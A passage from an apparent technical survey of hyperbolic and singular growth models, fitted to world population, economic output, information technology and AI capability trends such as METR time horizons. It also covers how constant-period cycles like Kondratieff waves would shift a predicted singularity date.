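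Johansen and Sornette make a similar case for population. They compare the slowdown since 1970 to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster until friction stops it. This rounding-off, as they call it, began about 80 years before their critical time, or only 4 per cent of the period they studied. It looks much larger when measured in doublings, because population had doubled fewer than four times since the start of their record.

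In *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) derive singular growth from inventions that combine earlier inventions. They point out that equations without outside limits cannot predict when growth will slow.

### What removes the singularity

In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback loop breaks because people become richer. Population growth rises with income up to some level, then falls as higher wages and more education lead parents to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. To keep up with accelerating technology, population has to grow ever faster, which takes ever higher incomes. Eventually income passes the turning point and population growth declines, without any famine or overcrowding. In Kremer's data, population growth peaked at 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s.

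New ideas may also become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this with a more general research equation:

dA/dt = g·L^ψ·A^φ.

Kremer's simple model has ψ = φ = 1. Jones argued for φ below 1, so that technology's growth rate falls as it advances unless the number of researchers rises. Kremer agreed that φ cannot be above 1. If it were, growth would have kept speeding up, but growth in income per head rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent during the nineteenth century, with no further jump of that size in the twentieth.

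Harder ideas are not enough to remove the singularity, however. As long as technology determines population, Jones's equation gives

δ = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ).

With α = 2/3 and ψ = 1, the case φ = 0, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, still gives δ = 2/3, and δ does not fall to zero until φ = −2. After the demographic transition, if population grows at a steady rate n regardless of technology, technology settles into exponential growth at rate ψ·n/(1−φ). If population is constant, technology grows more slowly than any exponential. Harder ideas combined with the transition therefore end faster-than-exponential growth, which harder ideas alone would not do at φ = 0.

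A third way to avoid the singularity is to add a term that opposes the feedback and grows faster than it does. In dx/dt = a·x²·(1 − x/M), growth is almost hyperbolic while x is far below M and stops as x approaches M. When x is a tenth of M, the extra term lowers the growth rate by only 10 per cent, which a noisy record could easily hide.

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) applies the same idea to an idealised measure of AI capability, X:

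dX/dt = F − a·X + a(p+q)·X² − a·p·q·X³.

F is a slowly rising outside push, such as investment. The linear term resists growth, the squared term is the feedback and the cubic term is saturation. If q = 0, the cubic term vanishes, and X becomes infinite in finite time once F passes a threshold. With a = 0.4, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, X rises slowly to about 0.63 as F rises to 0.115. The low resting point then disappears, and X rises rapidly to about 3.2, where it levels off. The model is an analogy, and its constants do not come from data. Growth stays bounded because q is positive, but nothing in the model explains why q should be positive for AI or how high the ceiling would be.

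### Automated research

Falling birth rates break the loop because research needs people. AI systems that did research could restore it, since better software would let the same computers do the work of more researchers. Ord shows this with Jones's equation. If research labour is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency A of the software, then L ∝ A for a fixed stock of computers, and

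dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+ψ).

The condition for a singularity is φ + ψ > 1, much like the one for knowledge and capital. Ord adds that A measures efficiency here, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour and does not include any gain in intelligence.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an early version in 1985. Sandberg reports that the model starts when machines reach roughly human ability, and that the singularity comes about four and a half years later if spending on AI is high. With a hundredth of that spending, it comes after only about 21 years.

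Recent work tries to measure the exponents. Chan and colleagues set out the feedback in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports their central estimates as ψ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01. The difference, δ, is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency raises its percentage growth rate by 31 per cent. If software efficiency were now doubling every 4.5 months, the singularity would be 17 months away.

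The result depends heavily on ψ being above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord assumes that ψ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If ψ were 1 and 1 − φ stayed at 1.01, δ would be −0.01 and there would be no singularity. If 1 − φ instead fell in proportion to ψ, δ would be 0.28.

Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random, which turns the single date into a spread of dates but does not change the condition for a singularity. If each improvement doubles efficiency, their formulas give an average wait of 19 months until the singularity, with a standard deviation of 7 months. The standard deviation stays at about 37 per cent of the average time left, however close the singularity is. They present such figures as illustrations, because nobody has measured the feedback directly. OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays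 of agent running time for each human workday in August 2026, but that does not measure how much research the agents add.

The equation also treats research labour as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues expect shortages of computing power or data to slow software progress. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that capital grows at most exponentially if firms can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of their capital and must pay for it.

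Time is another constraint, because each AI system takes a while to design and train before it can help with the next. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If every generation takes at least a month, growth can be double-exponential or faster but never infinite. Li and colleagues reach the same result for any fixed delay in putting improvements to use. For the same reason, Korotayev's population model stays finite when he runs it in yearly steps, and so do the step-by-step versions of the models by Bellina and colleagues. However, a fixed delay has little effect until the time left before the predicted singularity is only a few times as long as the delay. With a delay of one month, nearly all of the acceleration would still happen.

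## Fitting the trend and comparing it with rival curves

Feedback models allow many values of δ, so we need data to tell whether δ is above zero and when the singularity would occur. A careful fit starts with a plot that doesn't require choosing a critical time, t_c, and ends by testing whether the estimate of t_c changes when some of the data are left out.

### The fitting procedure

The first step is to plot the percentage growth rate against the level, with both axes logarithmic. The growth equation makes the rate a·x^δ, so the points should fall on a straight line with slope δ. A flat line means exponential growth. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) used such a plot because it avoids an arbitrary reference date, although growth rates are noisier than levels.

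World population growth averaged 0.57 per cent a year between 1 and 2 billion people and 1.44 per cent between 2 and 4 billion, according to Hart's dates for the doublings. The rate rose 2.5-fold while the population doubled, so δ is about 1.3. The rate was again 1.44 per cent between 4 and 8 billion, so δ is zero over that range. Fitting a single δ to the whole record would miss this change.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, also plot the reciprocal of the growth rate against time. For a power law, the reciprocal is δ·τ, which gives a straight line that reaches zero at t_c. (The growth rate they print has a stray minus sign.) In their 206 population figures, a power law with a singularity in 2026 fits about 290 years of growth, but not the past six decades. However, the figures come from numerically filtered estimates,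 and filtering makes neighbouring points agree more closely than independent estimates would.

The second step is to choose a critical time t_c and plot ln x against ln τ. A power law gives a straight line with slope z. The line steepens towards the present if t_c is too late and flattens if it is too early.

Next, we vary t_c, repeating the fit for every plausible year and summing the squared residuals each time. We keep all the years that fit nearly as well as the best one. If the errors are independent with a known standard deviation σ, the 95 per cent range contains every year whose sum is within 3.84σ² of the smallest.

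The errors around a fitted curve are often not independent, so their independence needs checking. The economist David Roodman makes this point in the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Any curve fits any record, even the Manhattan skyline, if the error term can absorb whatever is left over. Long runs of errors in the same direction reveal a wrong curve.

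The final check is to refit the curve without the earliest points, and then without the latest. If t_c moves a long way, the curve does not describe the whole record. Even a small change in the data can move it. *The Mathematics of Population Growth* (Yakovenko, 2024) put the singularity in 2026 using data up to 2022. The fit Yakovenko published a year later, using data up to 2023, put it in 2030.

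### Why many critical times fit almost equally well

Moving t_c later adds the same number of years to every τ. For old data this is a small proportional change, and a steeper exponent can offset most of it. Johansen and Sornette, for example, got exponents of −0.88, −1.01 and −1.14 for singularities fixed in 2030, 2040 and 2050.

Such curves differ little. The table compares an exact hyperbola with t_c = 2030 to curves that have later singularities but agree with it at both ends of the data.

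| Rival t_c | z, data 1700–1960 | Largest gap | z, data 1700–2000 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | −1.14 | 4% | −1.23 | 14% |
| 2100 | −1.48 | 10% | −1.73 | 33% |

A least-squares fit would roughly halve these gaps by letting the rival curve be slightly off at the ends. The 1960 fit was typically off by 7 per cent, so even a singularity in 2100 would have been hard to rule out with data of that quality. Adding another 40 years of data more than triples the gaps.

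The points that most constrain t_c are also the ones that rounding-off affects first. Yakovenko accounts for this by adding a slowdown to his curve, replacing τ with √(τ² + 32²), with times in years. He reports that singularities in 2040 and 2050 fit the population data up to 2000 well enough, but that no choice of slowdown time then fits the later points. His date of 2030 therefore depends on the shape he chose for the slowdown.

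A good fit can also leave open whether there is a singularity at all. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe population from 1929 to 1978 with two curves. One is exp[(t/T)^1.52], with T = 58.6 years, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. The other solves

dy/dt = (y/T)·exp(K·y),

where y is population relative to its starting value and K = 0.072. Here the percentage growth rate rises exponentially with population, and y becomes infinite after 2.12 units of T, or 124 years, which is 2053. The two curves agree fairly well over the data and differ completely afterwards.

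### Six records of information technology

The data on technology are better than the data on ancient population. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six series, one for performance and one for performance per dollar in each of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punch cards to optical disks, and the computing series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. They kept only the points that no earlier device had beaten, so that gaps in the data on ordinary devices would not matter.

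Their main curve is the general solution of the growth equation, with δ free to take any value. They write the exponent as λ = −δ. They also let errors be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially as the time between dates grows. Ignoring this correlation would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

In all six series, δ was statistically significantly above zero, so the researchers rejected constant doubling times. They then compared four curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. With 30 data points, for example, each parameter adds 3.4 points.

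| Curve | Parameters | Singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | no | rejected in all six series |
| Power law with free δ | 5 | yes | beat the two-piece curve only for bandwidth without cost |
| Double-exponential | 5 | no | worse than the power law in four series |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | 6 | no | better than the power law in five series |

The differences between the last three were too small for a firm ranking. So the data show that growth sped up, but not that it was heading for a singularity. A single change in the growth rate within a century is enough to reject an exponential, and the economist William Nordhaus had already found one in computing speed around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues wrote that the standard errors on the singularity dates were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

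They still doubted that the two-piece curve would forecast well. If the trend has changed once, the curve can't be used to predict when it will change again. They gave the same warning about their whole comparison, because they had fitted every curve to all the data they used to judge it.

An appendix gives a possible reason for the power law. If each innovation needs many separate steps and is complete when the last one is done, its completion time follows one of three standard types of distribution. If unit cost is minus the logarithm of the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given time, the three types give slower-than-exponential, exponential and singular growth. Growth is singular when there is a latest possible arrival date, at which the probability reaches 1 and the cost falls to zero. The derivation explains the shape of the curve, but the latest possible date is an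 assumption that would itself need evidence.

Later data showed progress slowing in several technologies. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Rieber and a co-author, reports that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The capacity of DRAM memory chips had doubled every 18 months, but from 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Hard-disk prices rose after floods damaged factories in Thailand in 2011, then stayed fairly flat. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, which means a constant doubling time, but a singularity requires one that shrinks.

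### World output as a sequence of exponentials

Hanson extended the idea of a break to all of human history. He fitted a sum of exponentials to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. Each term grows at a fixed rate, and faster terms start tiny but eventually outgrow the slower ones.

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Largest term since |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BC |
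| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 |

The average error was 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004, had an average error of 10 per cent.

The third mode seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry, so Hanson tried another way of combining two modes x and y, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary sum, a larger a makes the change sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. Three modes were now enough, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years and an average error of 1.7 per cent. The change to farming was sharp (a = 2.4), while the change to industry was so gradual (a = 0.094) that the new mode would become the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

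The comparison favours the exponentials more than it should. Both of Hanson's versions have eight adjustable constants, compared with three for a power law. An average error below 2 per cent is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the ancient figures, so some of the extra accuracy may come from fitting the curve to mistakes in the data. Since the paper was published, growth has been slower than either version implies. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, but the industrial mode should have doubled it in 15 years or less.

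Hanson's series of exponentials is also close to a hyperbola. In the three-mode version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the move to farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times during the farming era, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times with the move to industry. A line through these steps on the plot of growth rate against level has a slope of about 0.9, close to the slope of 1 for a hyperbola. If new modes kept arriving in the same proportions, each would last less than a hundredth as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time. A series of exponentials therefore avoids a singularity only if the series ends. Roodman makes the same objection to treating Hanson's model as an alternative to a singularity.

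### World output as random growth

The effects of plagues and wars on growth can last for centuries. A curve with independent errors around it cannot represent this, because a shock to one estimate leaves the next one unchanged. Roodman built a model in which random shocks hit output at every moment and then affect later growth. He described it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

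His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends with world output of $73.6 trillion in 2019. The fit gave a δ of about 0.55. He then simulated 10,000 histories from the starting point, and the real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In a sample of 20 histories, output became infinite by 3000 BC in one and had not done so by AD 5000 in others.

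For histories that start in 10,000 BC, the median date of the singularity is 1527. For those that start from actual output in 2019, the estimated median is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median, not the spread of individual histories around it or the possibility that the equation is wrong. In the fitted model, the chance of never reaching a singularity is 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity avoidable.

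Roodman tested the equation on data it had not been fitted to. For example, he fitted the model to output up to 1700, simulated the years to 1820, and compared the results with the actual figure for 1820. He did this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly over the percentiles of the simulated results. But the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and a correct model would produce three such values in a row among 14 only about 1 per cent of the time. The last four values, from 1990 onwards, were all at low percentiles.

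The Industrial Revolution was a larger jump than the earlier trend allows, and recent growth has been slower than the trend predicts. With δ = 0.55 and t_c = 2047, output should take 15 years to double from its 2000 level and 9 years to double from its 2019 level. The first doubling took 19 years. Roodman concludes that growth may speed up in episodes, though he knows of no simple equation that produces them.

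### How far back the evidence reaches

Garfinkel's main objection is that much of the early data is guesswork, often shaped by the same population models that researchers then test against it. Standard estimates show faster growth after AD 1 than before, but the difference depends on the figure used for AD 1.

If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 580 million in 1693, the average doubling time falls from about 1,770 years in the first period to 1,100 in the second, as hyperbolic growth requires. If the population in AD 1 was really 300 million, the doubling time instead rises from about 1,610 to 1,780 years, and growth no longer accelerates. An error of that size is quite possible. Radiocarbon evidence also suggests that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions, which look like a smooth rise when combined into a world total.

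Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth was irregular within each era, and that each era had a rough limit on how fast its economy could grow. Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether δ equals 1, although any δ above zero would produce a singularity. Roodman is right, but the early data are too weak to establish that growth accelerated before 1700, so they are also too weak to distinguish a δ of 0.55 from zero over that period.

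Yakovenko finds a break at almost the same point. In his fit, population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC and then gradually accelerated along a curve with a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1693, the yearly increase in population quadrupled and growth switched to the much steeper hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. If growth had stayed on the older curve, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

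Yakovenko's curve fails badly when the late points are removed. Someone who fitted it in 1700 would have dated the singularity 1,100 years later than someone who fitted it in 2000. The good hyperbolic fit also covers only about three centuries, in which population rose about tenfold.

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) defends hyperbolic growth over the past 2 million years, with a few interruptions. One of its hyperbolas would have become infinite in 104 BC, and the next would do so in 2037. But each interruption allows a new critical time, so the model gains flexibility the same way Hanson's does. It also gives little support to the 2037 date, since growth left an earlier hyperbola before reaching its singularity.

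### Are AI's doubling times shrinking or merely short?

Recent measures of AI cover only a few years, but they contain many doublings. The best known is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does.

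Doubling times then seemed to shrink. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for a fit starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had earlier given about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

On a singular curve, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero. METR's three fits all end in late 2025, so the first describes growth around mid-2022 and the last around the start of 2025. A line through those two points falls by 43 days a year and reaches zero early in 2027. By mid-2026, the doubling time should have been about 25 days.

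Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, and the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. A rough check gives a similar pace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings longer, and the models were released at most a year apart, so each doubling took about four months or less.

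Doubling times are therefore short, but the time-horizon data do not show that they have kept shrinking since 2024. Two exponentials joined at one break fit these figures at least as well as a singular curve. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by trial and reward, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. An average over many months could still hide a very recent acceleration.

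The measurements are also rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. Changing the tasks in January 2026 cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that various ways of handling these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a consistent error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

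Some of the earlier acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. Models thus crossed most of the easier range while doubling times seemed to drop.

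A different measure does show a recent speed-up. METR studied research at Anthropic and found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's broader estimate at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

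Even a real doubling of speed does not determine δ, because two rates show only that growth sped up once, and a singularity requires the rate to keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computers. Research has sped up without running short of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still come later.

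The choice of tasks also matters, because METR's horizon rests mainly on work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, using the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

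## Adding cycles of constant length

The simplest way to represent the bursts of growth that a smooth curve misses is to add a cycle of constant length in calendar time. The cycle's effect on the singularity depends on where it enters the model.

### Three places for the cycle

An additive cycle has a fixed size in the units of x:

x = C/τ + B·cos(Ωt + φ).

A cycle of fixed absolute size suits an outside disturbance that does not grow with the quantity it affects. A swing of 20 million people is 10 per cent of a population of 200 million, but only 0.25 per cent of 8 billion. A fixed size is rarely plausible for technology, because a slump in a large economy idles more machines than a slump in a small one.

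Multiplying the trend by 1 + ε·cos(Ωt + φ) adds a cycle whose amplitude is a constant fraction of the trend. Such a cycle describes changes in how intensively people use the technology they have. Factories stand idle in a slump, but people still know how to run them, so x returns to its trend afterwards. For example, Modis (2024), in *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, finds that energy use in the United States and energy use per head worldwide have each strayed up to 20 per cent above and below their long-term trends.

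A cycle can also go inside the growth coefficient:

dx/dt = a·[1 + ε·cos(Ωt + φ)]·x².

In these models, the pace of invention or investment rises and falls. A decade when the pace is high permanently raises the level of technology, which speeds up all later growth.

| Place of the cycle | Size relative to the trend as t_c nears | Can x fall? | Effect on t_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the level | shrinks to nothing | yes, far from t_c | none |
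| Multiplying the level | constant | yes, far from t_c | none |
| In the growth coefficient | grows from almost nothing to roughly ε | not if ε is below 1 | moves it by at most 2ε/Ω |

### How far a cycle in the growth coefficient moves the singularity

To solve the equation with the cycle in the coefficient, divide both sides by x² and integrate from x₀ at time t₀:

1/x₀ − 1/x = a·(t − t₀) + (aε/Ω)·[sin(Ωt + φ) − sin(Ωt₀ + φ)].

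x becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches 1/x₀. Without the cycle that takes T = 1/(a·x₀) years. With it,

t_c = t₀ + T − (ε/Ω)·[sin(Ωt_c + φ) − sin(Ωt₀ + φ)].

Each sine lies between −1 and 1, so the bracket lies between −2 and 2. The singularity therefore still occurs, at most 2ε/Ω years earlier or later. For a 50-year cycle with ε = 0.3, the maximum shift is 0.6/0.126, or about 4.8 years. This maximum is the same for any positive δ. It also doesn't depend on how distant the singularity is, because complete cycles cancel out and only the leftover part of a cycle shifts the date.

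The 1960 population curve reaches its singularity 66.9 years after the start of that year. With a 50-year cycle of ε = 0.3 in its growth coefficient, the singularity would come after 64.6 years (in 2024) if 1960 was a peak of the cycle, and after 68.6 years (in 2028) if it was a trough.

The cycle changes estimates of t_c much more than it changes t_c itself. Someone who estimated the time left as one divided by the growth rate, which is correct for a plain hyperbola, would get 51 years at the 1960 peak, when growth is 30 per cent above normal, and would predict a singularity in 2011. At a trough the same rule gives 96 years, or 2055. The estimates differ by 44 years and the true dates by only four. Someone fitting a short record can easily mistake one phase of a cycle for a change in the trend.

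### The accumulated-coefficient test

The same method works for a coefficient that varies in any way. Take

dx/dt = a(t)·x^(1+δ).

Separating the variables gives

x₀^−δ − x^−δ = δ·∫a dt,

with the integral running from t₀ to t. The curve blows up exactly when the accumulated coefficient, ∫a dt, reaches x₀^(−δ)/δ. If the total never gets that far, x stays finite at every date.

León, Peralta Hernández and Villa-Morales (2013), in *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations*, prove a more general version in which any suitable function b(x) replaces the power and the threshold is the integral of 1/b(x) from x₀ to infinity. Their stated conditions exclude a coefficient that decays to zero, but the proof does not need this restriction. For a constant coefficient, the test reduces to the integral Ord uses, which *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed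 delay differential equations* (2026) gives as an Osgood-type condition.

The singularity still occurs even if growth stops completely for a moment in every cycle. Suppose the coefficient is a·[1 + cos(Ωt)] with a 50-year period. Each cycle adds 50a to the coefficient's integral over time, so the integral rises without limit and eventually reaches the threshold for a singularity. For the 1960 population, that threshold is 66.9a, which the integral reaches during the second cycle.

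If the coefficient fades, x may never reach a singularity. A coefficient that starts at a₀ in 1960 and decays as exp(−s/50), where s is the number of years since then, halves about every 35 years, and its total over time never exceeds 50a₀. A singularity requires 66.9a₀, so x levels off at about four times its starting value. Adding a 50-year cycle with ε = 0.3 would raise the total to 52.4a₀ at most, which is still too little.

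Whether a fading coefficient prevents the singularity depends on how fast it fades. A coefficient of a₀/(1 + s/50) also falls towards zero, but its total grows logarithmically without limit, so the singularity still occurs, in 2100. So for predicting whether a singularity will occur, cycles in research effort matter less than a lasting decline in what that effort yields.

A comparison gives an upper limit on the singularity date even when the shape of the cycle is unknown. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) states that if growth never drops below some positive function g(x), and the integral of 1/g(x) from x₀ to infinity is finite, then the time to blow-up is at most that integral. With ε = 0.3, the coefficient never falls below 0.7a, so the 1960 population would reach its singularity within 66.9/0.7 ≈ 96 years. This limit is far looser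 than the 4.8-year limit on the shift, but it holds even if the cycle has no regular period.

León and colleagues also cover disturbances that change x itself and then feed back into growth, as a plague does when it kills future inventors. If the disturbance never exceeds 5 per cent of x₀ in either direction, the singularity in the 1960 example comes between 63.7 and 70.4 years after 1960. A disturbance that keeps accumulating can prevent the singularity. For example, if dx/dt = x² − 1 and x starts at 1, the steady loss exactly cancels the growth and x stays at 1.

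### A cycle that multiplies the level

With x = (C/τ)·[1 + ε·cos(Ωt)], the percentage growth rate is the sum of a trend part and a cyclical part:

(dx/dt)/x = 1/τ − εΩ·sin(Ωt)/[1 + ε·cos(Ωt)].

The cyclical part subtracts at most εΩ/√(1 − ε²) from the growth rate, which is about εΩ when ε is small. For ε = 0.05 and a 50-year period, that is 0.63 percentage points a year. The trend part, 1/τ, is smaller than this until about 160 years before t_c, so x declines for part of every cycle up to then. After that, the cycle makes growth faster or slower but x never declines.

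| Years before t_c | Trend growth, % a year | Slowest | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | −0.43 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.33 | −0.30 | 0.96 |
| 159 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

If the singularity falls in late 2026, the changeover comes around 1868. A larger cycle delays the changeover. With ε = 0.2, it comes 39 years before t_c, in about 1988.

The growth rates could in principle show which kind of cycle is present. A cycle in the level always changes growth by the same number of percentage points, while a cycle in the growth coefficient changes it by a fixed fraction, so the swings get wider as growth accelerates.

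### Is there a 50-year wave in world output?

The best-known candidate for a fixed-period cycle is the Kondratieff wave. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff described waves of about 50 years in prices, interest rates, trade and the output of coal and pig iron. Later writers tied each wave to a group of technologies. *Kondratieff Waves in the Global Studies Perspective* (Korotayev and Grinin, 2014) recounts one scheme in which steel and electricity led the third wave, oil and cars the fourth, and information technology the fifth.

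*A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) is the main statistical test for cycles in world output. It uses annual growth rates from 1871 to 2007. Spectral analysis splits the series into sine waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation belongs to each. The world wars and the Great Depression caused by far the largest swings, so Korotayev and Tsirel repeated the analysis with those years smoothed out.

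| Treatment of the data | Share of variation | Significance of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | about 5% | not significant |
| 1914–19 and 1939–46 replaced by their average growth | at most 8% | not significant |
| All of 1914–46 replaced by a constant, either 1.5% or 3.2% a year | about 20%, including a 17-year cycle | 6–7% alone, 4–5% with the 17-year cycle |

The significance figure is the chance that a series with no real cycle would produce a peak this high. The wave they found lasts 52 to 53 years, almost exactly three times as long as the 17-year cycle, so they treated the two as parts of a single wave. The result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only with that assumption.

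This is weak support. The record covers 2.6 waves, and the treatment that makes the wave stand out replaces 33 of the 137 years, leaving real data for only about two waves. Setting growth to 1.5 per cent throughout 1914–46 also puts a long slow stretch between two faster ones, which looks like half a wave. Using 3.2 per cent, the average for the whole period, largely avoids this.

Korotayev and Tsirel also averaged growth over the supposed upswings and downswings. One of their two sets of dates gives these rates, in per cent a year:

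| Period | Phase | World | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1850 | down | 0.88 | 2.04 |
| 1851–1875 | up | 1.26 | 2.45 |
| 1876–1894 | down | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| 1895–1913 | up | 2.57 | 2.94 |
| 1914–1946 | down | 1.50 | – |
| 1947–1973 | up | 4.84 | – |
| 1974–1991 | down | 3.05 | – |
| 1992–2007 | up | 3.49 | – |

From 1876 onwards, world growth alternates as expected between slower downswings and faster upswings, but the pattern doesn't hold earlier. Growth was faster in the downswing of 1876–1894 than in the preceding upswing. Korotayev and Tsirel attribute this to China, then the world's largest economy, where output fell by about a quarter between 1850 and 1870 during the Taiping Rebellion and the famines around it. Western growth does alternate over the same years. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a civil war in one country could outweigh the wave's effect on world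 growth.

The last rows of the table don't fit a hyperbola with an added cycle, in which each upswing would be faster than the one before. The upswing after 1992 was slower than the one after 1947. A downswing can't explain that, so the slowdown since the early 1970s must be part of the trend.

Taken at face value, the wave raises or lowers world growth by half a percentage point, about a sixth of the average rate. With ε = 1/6 and a period of 52 years, a cycle in the growth coefficient would move the singularity by at most 2.8 years. If the wave instead multiplies the level of output, the same half point corresponds to an ε of about 0.04. In both cases, a forecaster could leave the wave out of the model and lose little accuracy in t_c.

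### Objections and replies

Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020) acknowledge in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that most mainstream economists reject Kondratieff waves. Gregory Mankiw's widely used textbook has a section headed "Economic Fluctuations Are Irregular and Unpredictable". The American economist Murray Rothbard, quoted by Modis, called the Kondratieff cycle "the flimsiest 'cycle' of them all" and thought it looked regular for three and a half periods at most.

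Kondratieff fitted a trend curve, sometimes a cubic, to each series and looked for waves in what was left. Silverberg (2003) points out in *Long Waves* that without a good reason for choosing one trend over another, this method can produce almost any long cycle. Kondratieff also smoothed the remainder with a nine-year moving average. Hecht (2023) recounts in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* that Kondratieff's colleague Eugen Slutsky proved that a moving average can turn purely random numbers into regular-looking waves.

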